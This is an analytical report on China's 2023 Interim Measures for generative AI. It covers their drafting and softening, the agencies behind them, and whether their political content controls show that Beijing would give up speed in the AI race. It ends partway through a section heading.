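# What China's Content Controls on Generative AI Show About Political Control and the Race to the Frontier

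## China's rules on generative AI and the question they raise

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request; the best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Companies that offer it to the public in mainland China are governed by a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures). They must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing material the regulation prohibits, much of it political. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), a newspaper report from November 2026, still treats the Interim Measures as the governing rules. More than 700 million people in China used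 generative AI by the end of June.

Some observers take these content controls as proof that the Communist Party puts political control ahead of speed and would rather have a slower AI industry than one whose products it cannot control. They conclude that China is less likely to race to the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models at a given time, whatever the United States does.

The forecast matters for American policy. President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI development on the ground that Washington cannot let China get ahead, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026). That argument is much weaker if China would hold back anyway. But the same report gives some reason to doubt that it would. In an article published by the country's internet regulator, a Chinese official called AI a new channel of great-power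 rivalry. And Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have come close to the best systems from OpenAI and Anthropic while the content controls were in force.

Racing means giving up other goals, such as safety and control, to reach or pass the frontier before a rival. A government can spend heavily on AI without racing in this sense if it gives up nothing it cares about except money. A government can also race selectively. It could keep censorship, for example, and drop its precautions against accidents. The forecast is also a strong one because it is meant to hold "whatever the United States does". Beijing's present caution would not be enough to confirm it, because that caution would have to survive any move Washington might make.

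### The rules since 2022

The Interim Measures were the third in a series of regulations. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2023) describes the Chinese method as vertical, because each regulation covers one family of applications, and iterative, because officials issue another regulation when they find a gap. 解, 任 and 周, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, survey the series up to spring 2026 in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives exact dates for most of the regulations. These are the five rules that apply to public services.

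| Rule | In force since | Services covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | News feeds, short video, search ranking, shopping suggestions | Register influential algorithms; let users switch off personalisation; no unreasonable price differences between customers |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video, face swaps included | Register influential algorithms; mark content that could mislead; get separate consent before editing faces or voices |
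| Interim Measures | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Core socialist values; lawful training data; security assessment and filing for influential services |
| Labelling of AI content | 1 September 2025 | Generative services and the platforms that spread their output | A visible label, plus a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Human-like interaction services | 15 July 2026 | AI companions and other products built on continuing emotional contact | Safety assessment; no virtual partners or relatives for minors; steps against dependence |

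China's newer rules add to the earlier ones. The labelling measures apply to providers that already fall under the three earlier regulations, according to a translation by the law firm Sidley (2025), and Latham & Watkins warn makers of companion apps that the 2026 rules apply in addition to the older ones.

Most of the rules in the series have a political element. Article 1 of the 2022 rules, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists promoting socialist core values among their purposes. Sheehan traces those rules to 2017, when the party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms had replaced editors in deciding what people read. Much of the table has little to do with censorship, though, and covers problems that worry regulators in many countries, such as price discrimination, deepfakes and teenage loneliness.

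Sheehan ranks information control as the "overriding" motive behind China's AI rules, followed by addressing AI's social and economic harms, and then making China the world leader in AI. His ranking is about the best support a careful outsider has given to the claim that control comes before speed, though it also makes AI leadership a goal of the same policies. However, he worked from the April 2023 draft and later added a note that the final text was significantly less restrictive.

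### What the Interim Measures require

The official order, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), is dated 10 July 2023 and carries the names of seven agency heads. Four of its 24 articles matter most for this report.

Article 2 limits the regulation to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. So a laboratory can train, test and use a model of any size in-house, and the Interim Measures do not apply until it opens a service to people in China. The exemption is slightly narrower in practice, because a company that becomes a provider takes on duties that cover how it built the model. The full English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) includes rules on the sources of training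 data (Article 7) and a duty to explain that data to inspectors (Article 19).

Article 3 commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security, and to supervision that is "inclusive and prudent" in the wording of Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a second translation. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it covers anything from a data leak to a threat to party rule. The government's question-and-answer sheet, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, opens by citing Xi Jinping's instruction at a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risk. Read literally, these statements contradict the claim that control ranks first, but balance is easy to declare, and they leave open which goal takes priority when development and security conflict.

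Article 4 holds the political core. Providers and users must uphold core socialist values, the party's official list of twelve virtues, which runs from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. The article then bans content that

- incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system;
- endangers national security and interests, or harms the nation's image;
- incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability;
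- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination;
- is violent, obscene, false or harmful.

Some of these bans would look ordinary in a European statute, but those covering "the nation's image" and "social stability" would not, and they are broad enough to cover most criticism of the government. Little on the list was new in 2023, since the AGORA text presents the items as examples of what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. Together, Articles 4 and 9 give a chatbot's owner roughly the same responsibilities that Chinese law had already given a website's owner. The rest of Article 4 deals with discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy.

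Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms in the registry that the 2022 rules created. The Interim Measures never define the phrase, but on a plain reading it covers any chatbot with a large audience. In practice, the requirements have since grown beyond the text of the article. Writing in 2026, 解 and colleagues describe the duty as a security assessment plus a filing or registration of the generative service itself, which is a fuller procedure than filing an algorithm.

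Article 21 mostly refers to other laws for penalties. An amendment to one of them, the Cybersecurity Law, introduced tougher penalties on 1 January 2026, including fines on companies of up to 10 million yuan, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed*. A large developer could easily pay that, but suspension of its service, which Article 21 also allows in serious cases, would harm it far more.

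### The CAC and the NDRC

Two of the seven signatories represent the two sides of Article 3. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and online content. Sheehan calls controlling that content the CAC's reason for existing, and found that the agency led work on all the early AI rules. It raised the topics with the party leadership, wrote the drafts, and brought in other ministries as co-signatories at the end to win their support and their help with enforcement.

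The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promotes growth by preparing the five-year plans, reviewing large investment projects and steering industrial policy. Going by Sheehan's list of signatories, it signed neither the recommendation rules nor the deep synthesis rules. On the Interim Measures, its head is listed second, after the CAC's. A growth agency's signature on a censorship rule suggests that the planners may have changed the text, but does not prove it, since the CAC routinely collects signatures.

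The NDRC has stayed involved, issuing the 2026 rules on human-like services jointly with the CAC and three other agencies. Latham & Watkins lists it among the bodies that enforce those rules. Two July 2026 headlines in a law firm's monthly digest, 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), show how the two agencies divide the work. The CAC announced that a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products, while the NDRC announced that it was speeding up work on a national AI law.

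### Where political alignment enters a model

Political alignment means training or filtering a model so that its answers follow the party's line. A developer can do this at several stages.

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers an enormous body of text and has the model predict, billions of times, which fragment of a word comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. The model gains most of its knowledge of the world at this stage. The choice of text can have political effects. If the developer strips out foreign news coverage of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, for example, the model learns less about them. Article 7 of the Interim Measures mentions pretraining and calls for lawful sources and data of better quality,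 accuracy and diversity. The 2026 rules on human-like services go further and require the training data itself to comply with socialist core values.

A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains the model on example answers to sample questions, has people or other AI systems grade its attempts, and adjusts its parameters towards the answers with higher grades. This teaches the model to be polite and to refuse requests for bomb recipes. A Chinese developer can use the same method to teach it to recite the official position on Taiwan or to change the subject. Two articles of the Interim Measures apply to this stage. Article 8 requires clear rules for the workers who label data, and Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it and correct the model through further training.

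A filter is a program separate from the model that checks the user's question, or the answer as the model generates it, and blocks what it catches. It uses either a list of keywords or a smaller model trained for the job. The national standard on security for these services, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has separate chapters on training data, the model and safety measures, so a provider has to address all three.

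How a control works in practice depends on where the developer applies it. A filter does not change the model's abilities, and it stays on the company's servers when someone downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run or alter it). The effects of post-training and of cuts to the pretraining data are in the parameters, so they remain in the downloaded copy. Of these methods, cutting pretraining data is the most likely to remove useful knowledge along with unwelcome knowledge.

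### Control of output and limits on capability

A developer could follow every rule described so far and still build the most capable model in the world. The Interim Measures restrict what a public service may say, but they don't limit what a model is able to do or how far a developer may go in making it more capable. Such a limit might be a cap on the computing power used in a training run, a ban on systems that act for long periods without supervision, or an order to stop training until the developer can show that the model stays under control. Article 6 instead encourages the development of Chinese algorithms and chips, shared computing power and public stores of training data.

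A chatbot that insults the Chinese Communist Party is a different problem from loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against the intentions of the people or states that run them. Observers who confuse the two will count every refusal by a Chinese chatbot as a sign of caution about powerful AI, even though a model that declines to discuss Xi Jinping can be excellent at mathematics or at breaking into computers.

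The ethics review measures of March 2026, which are not in the table, are the closest thing to a capability limit in the survey by 解 and colleagues. They apply to universities, research institutes and companies that carry out AI research and development in China, with no exemption for work that never reaches the public. Outside experts must review projects in three high-risk classes. One class is highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings, which concerns what a model can do. Another is algorithms able to steer public thinking, which is a political concern. But a review is much weaker than a cap on capability, and a developer whose earlier filing included an ethics review can skip the expert stage.

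Controls on output could still slow progress in capability indirectly. Compliance takes staff and time, and some of the training methods it involves may reduce a model's performance. A heavy enough burden would hold Chinese developers back from the frontier even if no rule mentioned capability.

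## What a censorship rule can show about a government's priorities

The argument that content controls will slow China's AI development has two steps. The first is that the rules show Beijing values control above speed, and the second is that a government with those priorities will not race. In *A Red Flag?*, Abiri and Huang (2023), who both teach law at Chinese universities, made a careful case for the first step. They conclude that regulators meant the Interim Measures to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons.

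The evidence is mostly about liability. China's regulation on generative AI requires providers to take "effective" measures to keep their output accurate. Chinese law usually judges effectiveness by results, and the regulation has no exemption for a company that took reasonable care. The authorities can therefore penalise a company for a bad answer however hard it tried to prevent one, which gives companies a reason to be very cautious.

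This is good evidence of a burden, but it doesn't show that regulators wanted one. Governments impose safety rules on airlines without wanting fewer flights. Abiri and Huang also describe strong state backing for Baidu, Alibaba and other companies trying to overtake their American rivals, and a government that wanted slower AI would be unlikely to provide it.

### Three meanings of "control first"

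People who say that Beijing puts control first can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the government always picks whichever policy gives it the most control, and considers speed only to break a tie. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

They may mean that the government weighs speed against control and will give up a little of one for enough of the other. This is true of nearly every government, and it is enough to support the claim in *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on American AI policy, that China "doesn't prioritize AI leadership at all costs".

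Or they may mean that control is a minimum. The government fixes a level of compliance that services must reach and then wants AI to advance as fast as possible:

maximise S(x) subject to K(x) ≥ c

Here x is the set of policies the government chooses, S is the speed of AI progress under those policies, K is how well AI services comply with the party's line, and c is the lowest compliance the government will accept. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* calls information control a "core design requirement" of Chinese AI governance. That phrase fits this third meaning best, because engineers who have met a requirement go back to improving the product.

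An invented example shows how hard it is to tell these governments apart. Suppose Beijing has four options, each scored out of 100 for speed and for compliance.

| Policy (illustrative) | Speed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No political rules | 100 | 20 |
| Filters and post-training | 97 | 90 |
| Filters, post-training and purged training data | 80 | 96 |
| No public chatbots | 60 | 100 |

A government that always puts control ahead of speed bans public chatbots. A government that requires a compliance score of at least 90 chooses filters and post-training, the fastest policy that meets the requirement. But a government that trades compliance against speed makes the same choice if it thinks a point of compliance is worth half a point of speed. Filters and post-training then score 142, with 97 for speed and 45 for compliance, and no other policy scores above 128.

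An observer can learn roughly what c is from the resulting rules, but not how much speed the government gives up to meet it, which is three points in this example. Now suppose that political rules of every kind slow AI by a further 37 points. The government with a minimum of 90 still chooses filters and post-training, under the same rules as before, and loses 40 points of speed in total. The government that trades control against speed drops its political rules, because filters and post-training now score only 105 and having no rules scores 110. An observer can therefore tell the two governments apart only by watching what they do when control requires giving up a lot of speed.

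Beijing licenses public chatbots, so it is hard to argue that it always gives control strict priority. Its older censorship was not absolute either. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), a survey of research on authoritarian technology, describes how the Chinese state leaves some criticism of the government online because central authorities use it to monitor what is going on.

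The two remaining possibilities, trading and the minimum, lead to different forecasts about racing. A government with a minimum would hold back only if c were so hard to meet that its developers could not keep up. If c were easy to meet, the government would keep its censorship and race in every other respect. The forecast that China will hold back "whatever the United States does" also depends on c staying the same when American companies pull ahead, and it may well change. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how any system that predicts threats punishes harmless people if its threshold for raising the alarm is low and misses real dangers if the threshold is high. The article gives China as an example of a state that tightens its controls and then abruptly loosens them. It is about AI as an instrument of repression, but a chatbot's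 filter has the same problem, since a strict one also blocks harmless questions.

In this model, c covers only the content that AI services produce. A minimum level of human control over the AI systems themselves would be a separate constraint.

### How much the rules should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much the existence of the Interim Measures should count. Take two hypotheses:

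- H1: Beijing puts control first and will give up a lot of speed for it.
- H2: Beijing wants both control and speed, and thinks control is cheap.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. The odds on H1 after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the observation under H1 and divided by its probability under H2. All the probabilities below are illustrative, and the last row is hypothetical.

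| Observation | Likely under H1 | Likely under H2 | Belief in H1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| Political rules for public chatbots | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Officials soften a draft under competitive pressure | 30% | 70% | 32% |
| Officials keep a costly control for years while a rival pulls ahead | 60% | 10% | 74% |

The rules barely change the odds, because both kinds of government would probably have written them. The party censored newspapers, search engines and social media long before ChatGPT, and a party that believed control required little sacrifice would naturally extend it to chatbots. If the probability of seeing these rules is 0.95 under H1, that Beijing puts control first, and 0.85 under the alternative, then belief in H1 rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. The shift is also small from other starting points. Someone who was 80% sure of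 H1 should move only to about 82%.

Chinese officials softened the draft between April and July 2023, which is much stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds by 30/70 and lowers belief in H1 to about 32%. However, the strength of this evidence depends on why they softened the draft. If they dropped certain terms because no company could have met them, a government that puts control first might have dropped them too. The probabilities of softening under the two hypotheses would then be closer together, and the evidence would be weaker.

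The most useful observations are those that one kind of government would produce often and the other rarely. The last row of the table is one. Others would be

- a limit on the training of models that no member of the public will ever use;
- a decision to withhold chips or money from a leading laboratory because its models were politically unreliable;
- a decision to relax a control soon after evidence that it was slowing the best laboratories.

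Either of the first two would be strong evidence for H1, and the third would be strong evidence for H2. The cost of compliance also matters a great deal, because both hypotheses predict that a government would keep a control that costs almost nothing.

### The prediction that censorship would hold China back

In 2023 several writers argued that censorship would do serious harm to China's AI development. Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia who teaches at Yale, focused on data in the South China Morning Post's *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy* (2023). He argued that because language models learn from text and censorship reduces the amount of text, China would end up with "small language models". As a rough measure of censorship, he used the 2022 internet freedom ratings from the American organisation Freedom House. China scored 2 out of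 35 on limits to content, where a higher score means fewer limits, against an average of 20 for the 70 countries surveyed.

Roach admitted that nobody could measure the effect precisely, and the rating is a poor substitute for a measurement. It covers what people in China can read and publish online, not what a company can collect for training. A Chinese developer can also train on foreign text. Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem* describes data flowing in both directions, so that censored text affects models built in democracies and text from democracies improves AI in authoritarian states.

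Censorship changes what a model learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. This is good evidence that censored text gives a model different political associations. But it isn't evidence that the model gets worse at programming or mathematics, which matter more for reaching the frontier.

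The shortage of data may be more serious for the censors' own software. People who fear punishment watch what they write, so their text contains less information about what they think, and an AI system trained on it becomes less accurate at censorship. Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), and he found the pattern in an experiment with Chinese censorship data. Foreign posts can fill part of the gap, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but political discussion inside China often differs sharply in language and style from discussion on Western platforms. If developers' filters have the same weakness, they will either miss more forbidden answers or block more harmless ones. Heavy repression would then make meeting c more of a burden, though mainly by making chatbots more annoying to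 use.

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, *Foreign Affairs*, 2023) argued more broadly that developers did not understand their models well enough to restrict them precisely, so every restriction also made them somewhat less useful. Developers everywhere faced this problem, but the penalties for mistakes in China forced companies there to be more cautious. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine suggest 1989. The article also warned that the April 2023 draft would make developers verify the accuracy of their training material, which is close to impossible for text collected from the whole web.

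Chinese researchers told the three authors that their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The authors advised Americans not to worry about an imminent Chinese surge, but allowed that Chinese AI might improve markedly. It did so in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the United States with a new model. American Affairs, a policy journal, now describes China as America's only peer competitor in AI.

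China's progress under the content controls contradicts the prediction that censorship would keep it well behind, and should lower estimates of how much the controls slow its AI development. China might still have advanced faster without them. The size of the gap doesn't isolate the effect of censorship, because the gap has other likely causes. Toner, Xiao and Ding also blamed China's dependence on foreign research and American chips, and found 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Direct tests of how political training affects a model are better evidence of what censorship does than the size of the gap.

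Marianne Lu, then an undergraduate at Stanford, had disputed the prediction. In the South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, she pointed out that the rules apply to public chatbots, while much of the economic and military value of AI lies elsewhere. One of her examples was a Huawei model for coal mines that checks camera images for faults in the ropes on mine cars. Employees of Chinese technology companies told her that the government was much more lenient towards AI than towards social media. She also reported that many companies outsourced compliance to the firms that already handled it for their social media platforms, which suggests that they did not have to build everything from scratch.

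Her evidence is a set of conversations, but her central point follows from the exemption in Article 2, which may be narrower than she assumed. Abiri and Huang argue that "the public" in Chinese law includes companies, so a model that any business can sign up to use would still fall under the rules. On that reading, the exemption covers a mining model for one industrial partner but not a general model for sale to any buyer.

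### When political control helps AI: the case of facial recognition

Roach and the *Foreign Affairs* article assumed that control and progress conflict. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found the opposite for facial recognition in China. They asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI, whether the AI then reduces unrest, and whether police contracts make the sellers more innovative.

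The study combined several sets of records. It used a database of world news to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. It picked out 28,023 contracts between security agencies and AI firms from nearly three million government contracts, and it identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. Official software registrations showed what each firm had released and when.

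They found that when unrest in a prefecture, the administrative level below a province, rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Because unrest may coincide with other local changes that increase buying, the economists also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

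The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places where the police already had a lot of facial recognition. Having one standard deviation more of it reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, although some versions of this estimate are only weakly significant. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other agencies made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign of modern, well-run local government.

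To measure innovation, Beraja and colleagues followed firms before and after their first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had each released, on average, about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. There was no sign that the firms were already growing faster before the contract. The economists then compared them with firms whose first contracts came from other agencies in prefectures with similar unrest. The security contractors released more software in all six versions of this comparison, and the difference was statistically significant in five. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts do not seem to have suffered.

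The result may not carry over to language models. The state buys facial recognition to meet its political needs, but those same needs lead it to restrict public chatbots. A developer could still sell language models to the police, for example to sort reports or search through messages, and spend the revenue on better models. But that benefit would come from the police contracts, not from the content controls, which would still be a burden.

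Facial recognition and language models also learn from different data. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), which reports earlier work by one of the four economists, David Yang, attributes the advantage of Chinese firms to the huge amounts of surveillance data they get through police work. A company could hardly collect so many faces by itself. Language models learn mostly from text that people publish, and the state has no comparable private supply of it. Repression gives firms more faces to learn from when it adds cameras, but it also reduces the supply of honest text by making people afraid to write what they think.

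The kind of innovation also differs. Beraja and colleagues counted new software products and major upgrades, most of which they call "micro-inventions", meaning small improvements rather than breakthroughs. Reaching the frontier in language models takes very large training runs and new methods, and a count of software releases is weak evidence of either. The economists also studied only facial-recognition firms, so they could not tell whether the gains in facial recognition came at the expense of other kinds of AI.

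So the study is a strong counterexample to the idea that political control must slow AI, but weak evidence about chatbots in particular. It also makes a government's priorities harder to infer from its policies, because when control and progress support each other, the government doesn't have to choose between them and its behaviour doesn't show which it would give up.

### The regulator's mandate and the leadership's ranking

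The argument also treats "Beijing" as one decision-maker, although the CAC, a content regulator, led the work on the early AI rules. An agency with that job is likely to treat a chatbot as a new source of online content and apply its existing rules for websites. The result would look like a national decision to put control first, even if the leadership had never compared control with speed.

Some Chinese criticism of the draft fits this explanation. Abiri and Huang report that Xu Ke, a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics, saw a contradiction between managing online content and regulating a general technology, and warned that the regulator's tools might not suit its goals. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because Xu was criticising the tools and made no claim about what the leadership wanted.

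In the probability example, this explanation makes the rules even less informative. If the CAC would have written them regardless of how the leadership ranked its priorities, the rules are equally likely under H1 and H2, and the probability of H1 stays at 50%.

This explanation has limits, though, because the party's leaders knew about the CAC's project and let it go ahead. They also left AI with a content regulator when they could have given the lead to an economic or science ministry. The rules therefore show at least that the leadership accepted political control of chatbots despite whatever drawbacks it expected. A dispute between the CAC and the ministries responsible for growth would reveal more about how the leaders themselves rank control and growth, especially if they had to settle it.

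## How the 2023 rules were drafted and softened

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, the day Alibaba unveiled its Tongyi Qianwen model, according to Hong Kong Free Press. It took comments until 10 May and issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies in July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls this an unusually quick turnaround. The rules on recommendation algorithms took four months from draft to signature and the deep synthesis rules took ten, going by the dates in Sheehan's (2024) *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*.

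Because both versions are public, anyone can check which controls Beijing loosened after companies and experts objected, and which it kept.

### The draft and the final text, clause by clause

The left-hand version below follows Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The right-hand version follows the AGORA text.

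| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public in mainland China (Art. 2) | Narrower |
| Research and non-public use | No exemption | Exempt (Art. 2) | Relaxed |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to increase them (Art. 7) | Relaxed |
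| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) | Relaxed |
| Banned output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Promptly stop and remove it, correct the model, report to the authorities (Art. 14) | Deadline dropped, reporting added |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty (Art. 20) | None of its own (Art. 21) | Relaxed |
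| Real names | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such clause | Dropped |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services able to sway opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) | Narrower |
| Promoting development | One sentence of support (Art. 3) | Equal weight for development and security; support for applications, chips, shared computing power and public data (Arts 3, 5, 6) | Expanded |
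| Political content | Output must reflect core socialist values; list of bans (Art. 4) | Providers and users must uphold core socialist values; longer list of bans (Art. 4) | Kept |

The drafters reworded the political clause without making it clearly looser. They dropped a ban on anything that "may upset economic order or social order", which could have covered almost any bad news. They also replaced a ban on content containing subversion, which read literally might have covered a history of the French Revolution, with a ban on content that incites it. But they added bans on endangering national security and interests, harming the nation's image and undermining social stability. Providers remained responsible as producers of whatever their models generate, and the final text put users under the same political duties. Sun and Zeng note in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative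 AI Services* that the final text also gave the CAC the power to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

The accuracy clauses changed most, but no developer could have met the original ones, so their removal is weak evidence of the drafters' priorities. The replacement, which requires "effective measures", may also be stricter than it looks. Sun and Zeng read this phrase as a shift from judging results to judging conduct, so that a company complies if it tries hard enough. Abiri and Huang expected the authorities to keep judging results. The wording allows both readings, and only enforcement could show which one applies.

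Companies could have met the three-month deadline, but The China Project explains that they would have had to retrain outside their normal development cycle and keep older models up to date as well, a particular burden for people who publish open-weight models. In the final text, the CAC kept retraining as one of the remedies but dropped the deadline. In exchange, it required providers to report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft had not done.

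Two other deletions hardly mattered. One was the maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 at the time, which would not have troubled Baidu or Alibaba, and regulators kept the power to suspend a service. The other was the real-name clause, which had only applied a duty from the Cybersecurity Law, and that law stayed in force. According to Sheehan, the deep synthesis rules, which cover most generative AI, also required users to register with their real names. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, nevertheless concluded on the day of publication that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously.

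The narrower security assessment requirement mainly helps small or specialised services, such as a photo-retouching tool. Popular chatbots need the assessment under both the draft and the final rules. Jia and Wang also noticed that the final text no longer states that the assessment must come before launch, but in practice it still happens before launch.

Some of the loosening reduced protections for users. The final text dropped the draft's ban on companies building profiles of people from what they typed into a chatbot. It also narrowed the duty to prevent addiction from all users to minors. These changes eased the burden on companies without weakening the party's political control.

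That weakens the softening as evidence that Beijing will trade control for speed. The earlier example assumed a 30% chance that a control-first government would soften the draft, which lowered the probability that China has such a government to 32%. But a control-first government could have accepted most of these changes comfortably. If its chance of softening the draft was 50%, the probability falls only to 44%.

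### Who brought the changes about

The public debate is the best-documented part of the drafting process. Sheehan described it before he had seen the final text, so the outcome did not shape his account. Scholars, companies and policymakers were then discussing how to keep content controls without stifling a young industry. In May, the law firm Han Kun (2023) published a commentary on the draft's practical problems and suggested ways to address them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), researchers held roundtables and wrote articles proposing specific changes, and the final text adopted many of their suggestions. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase familiar in party circles.

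This makes it likely that expert comment shaped the text, at least on training data, where the requests and the revision match closely. But officials may have reached the same view on their own, or used the experts' arguments to justify a decision they had already made.

The evidence on lobbying is thinner. The Carnegie Endowment reports that big technology companies, Baidu in particular, quietly lobbied for changes similar to those the scholars wanted. Baidu had a motive, since it had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft appeared. Sun and Zeng add Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes affiliated with government bodies such as the industry ministry. But they write only that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts, and neither account matches a company to a clause. At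 least one company had influenced the previous set of rules. Sheehan found that Tencent had persuaded officials to use the bland term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes", though changing a name is easier than removing a duty.

The influence of the other ministries is harder to judge, because the main evidence is their signatures. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in signing the final text: the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The Carnegie Endowment treats the NDRC's place directly after the CAC as a sign of the NDRC's growing influence, because the order of signatures partly reflects bureaucratic weight. The China Project draws a similar conclusion from the NDRC and the science ministry being listed above the ministries of industry and public security.

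The order of the signatories is weak evidence, though, because the agencies after the CAC appear in the standard sequence in which China's central government lists its departments. Article 16 uses the same sequence to name the bodies that supervise generative AI. By Sheehan's lists, the CAC had also added signatories to its earlier rules, three for recommendation algorithms and two for deep synthesis. The 2023 rules differed in having more signatories and in including agencies whose main business is growth, education and research.

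The Carnegie Endowment points to better evidence of the NDRC's influence, which is that what the party calls consistency evaluations required officials to assess how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. If these evaluations already applied to the April draft, they would have given the NDRC a formal way to object to it.

The dates complicate the idea that the ministries forced the CAC to retreat. According to the official order, a CAC meeting approved the Interim Measures on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed. The seven agency heads signed on 10 July. Close observers missed the May approval; Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, were still waiting in late June for the CAC to consider the comments.

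On its face, the order means that the CAC approved the softened text in May and made most of its concessions quickly and under its own name. The growth ministries could have pressed for these concessions informally before then. They could also have changed the wording over the next seven weeks, because an order of this kind records approval and agreement but doesn't list amendments.

Top leaders may have mattered more than companies or ministries. In the official question-and-answer sheet, the government gives the Politburo instruction of 28 April, less than three weeks after the draft came out, as the first reason for the Interim Measures. It does not mention lobbying. Chinese agencies cite Xi Jinping routinely, so this may be a formality. But the timing fits the idea that the leadership signalled that it wanted faster progress and the CAC adjusted its text. The process may have resembled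 the one Sheehan found in his research on the earlier rules, in which Xi set the general direction and left the details to officials, who drew on scholars and companies for ideas.

None of these accounts describes an open dispute between the CAC and the NDRC that the leaders had to settle. The episode therefore shows only that the CAC gave way on some points in a climate that favoured growth, not what the leaders would have done if growth had required giving up the political clauses.

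### Retreat, support for industry, or neither

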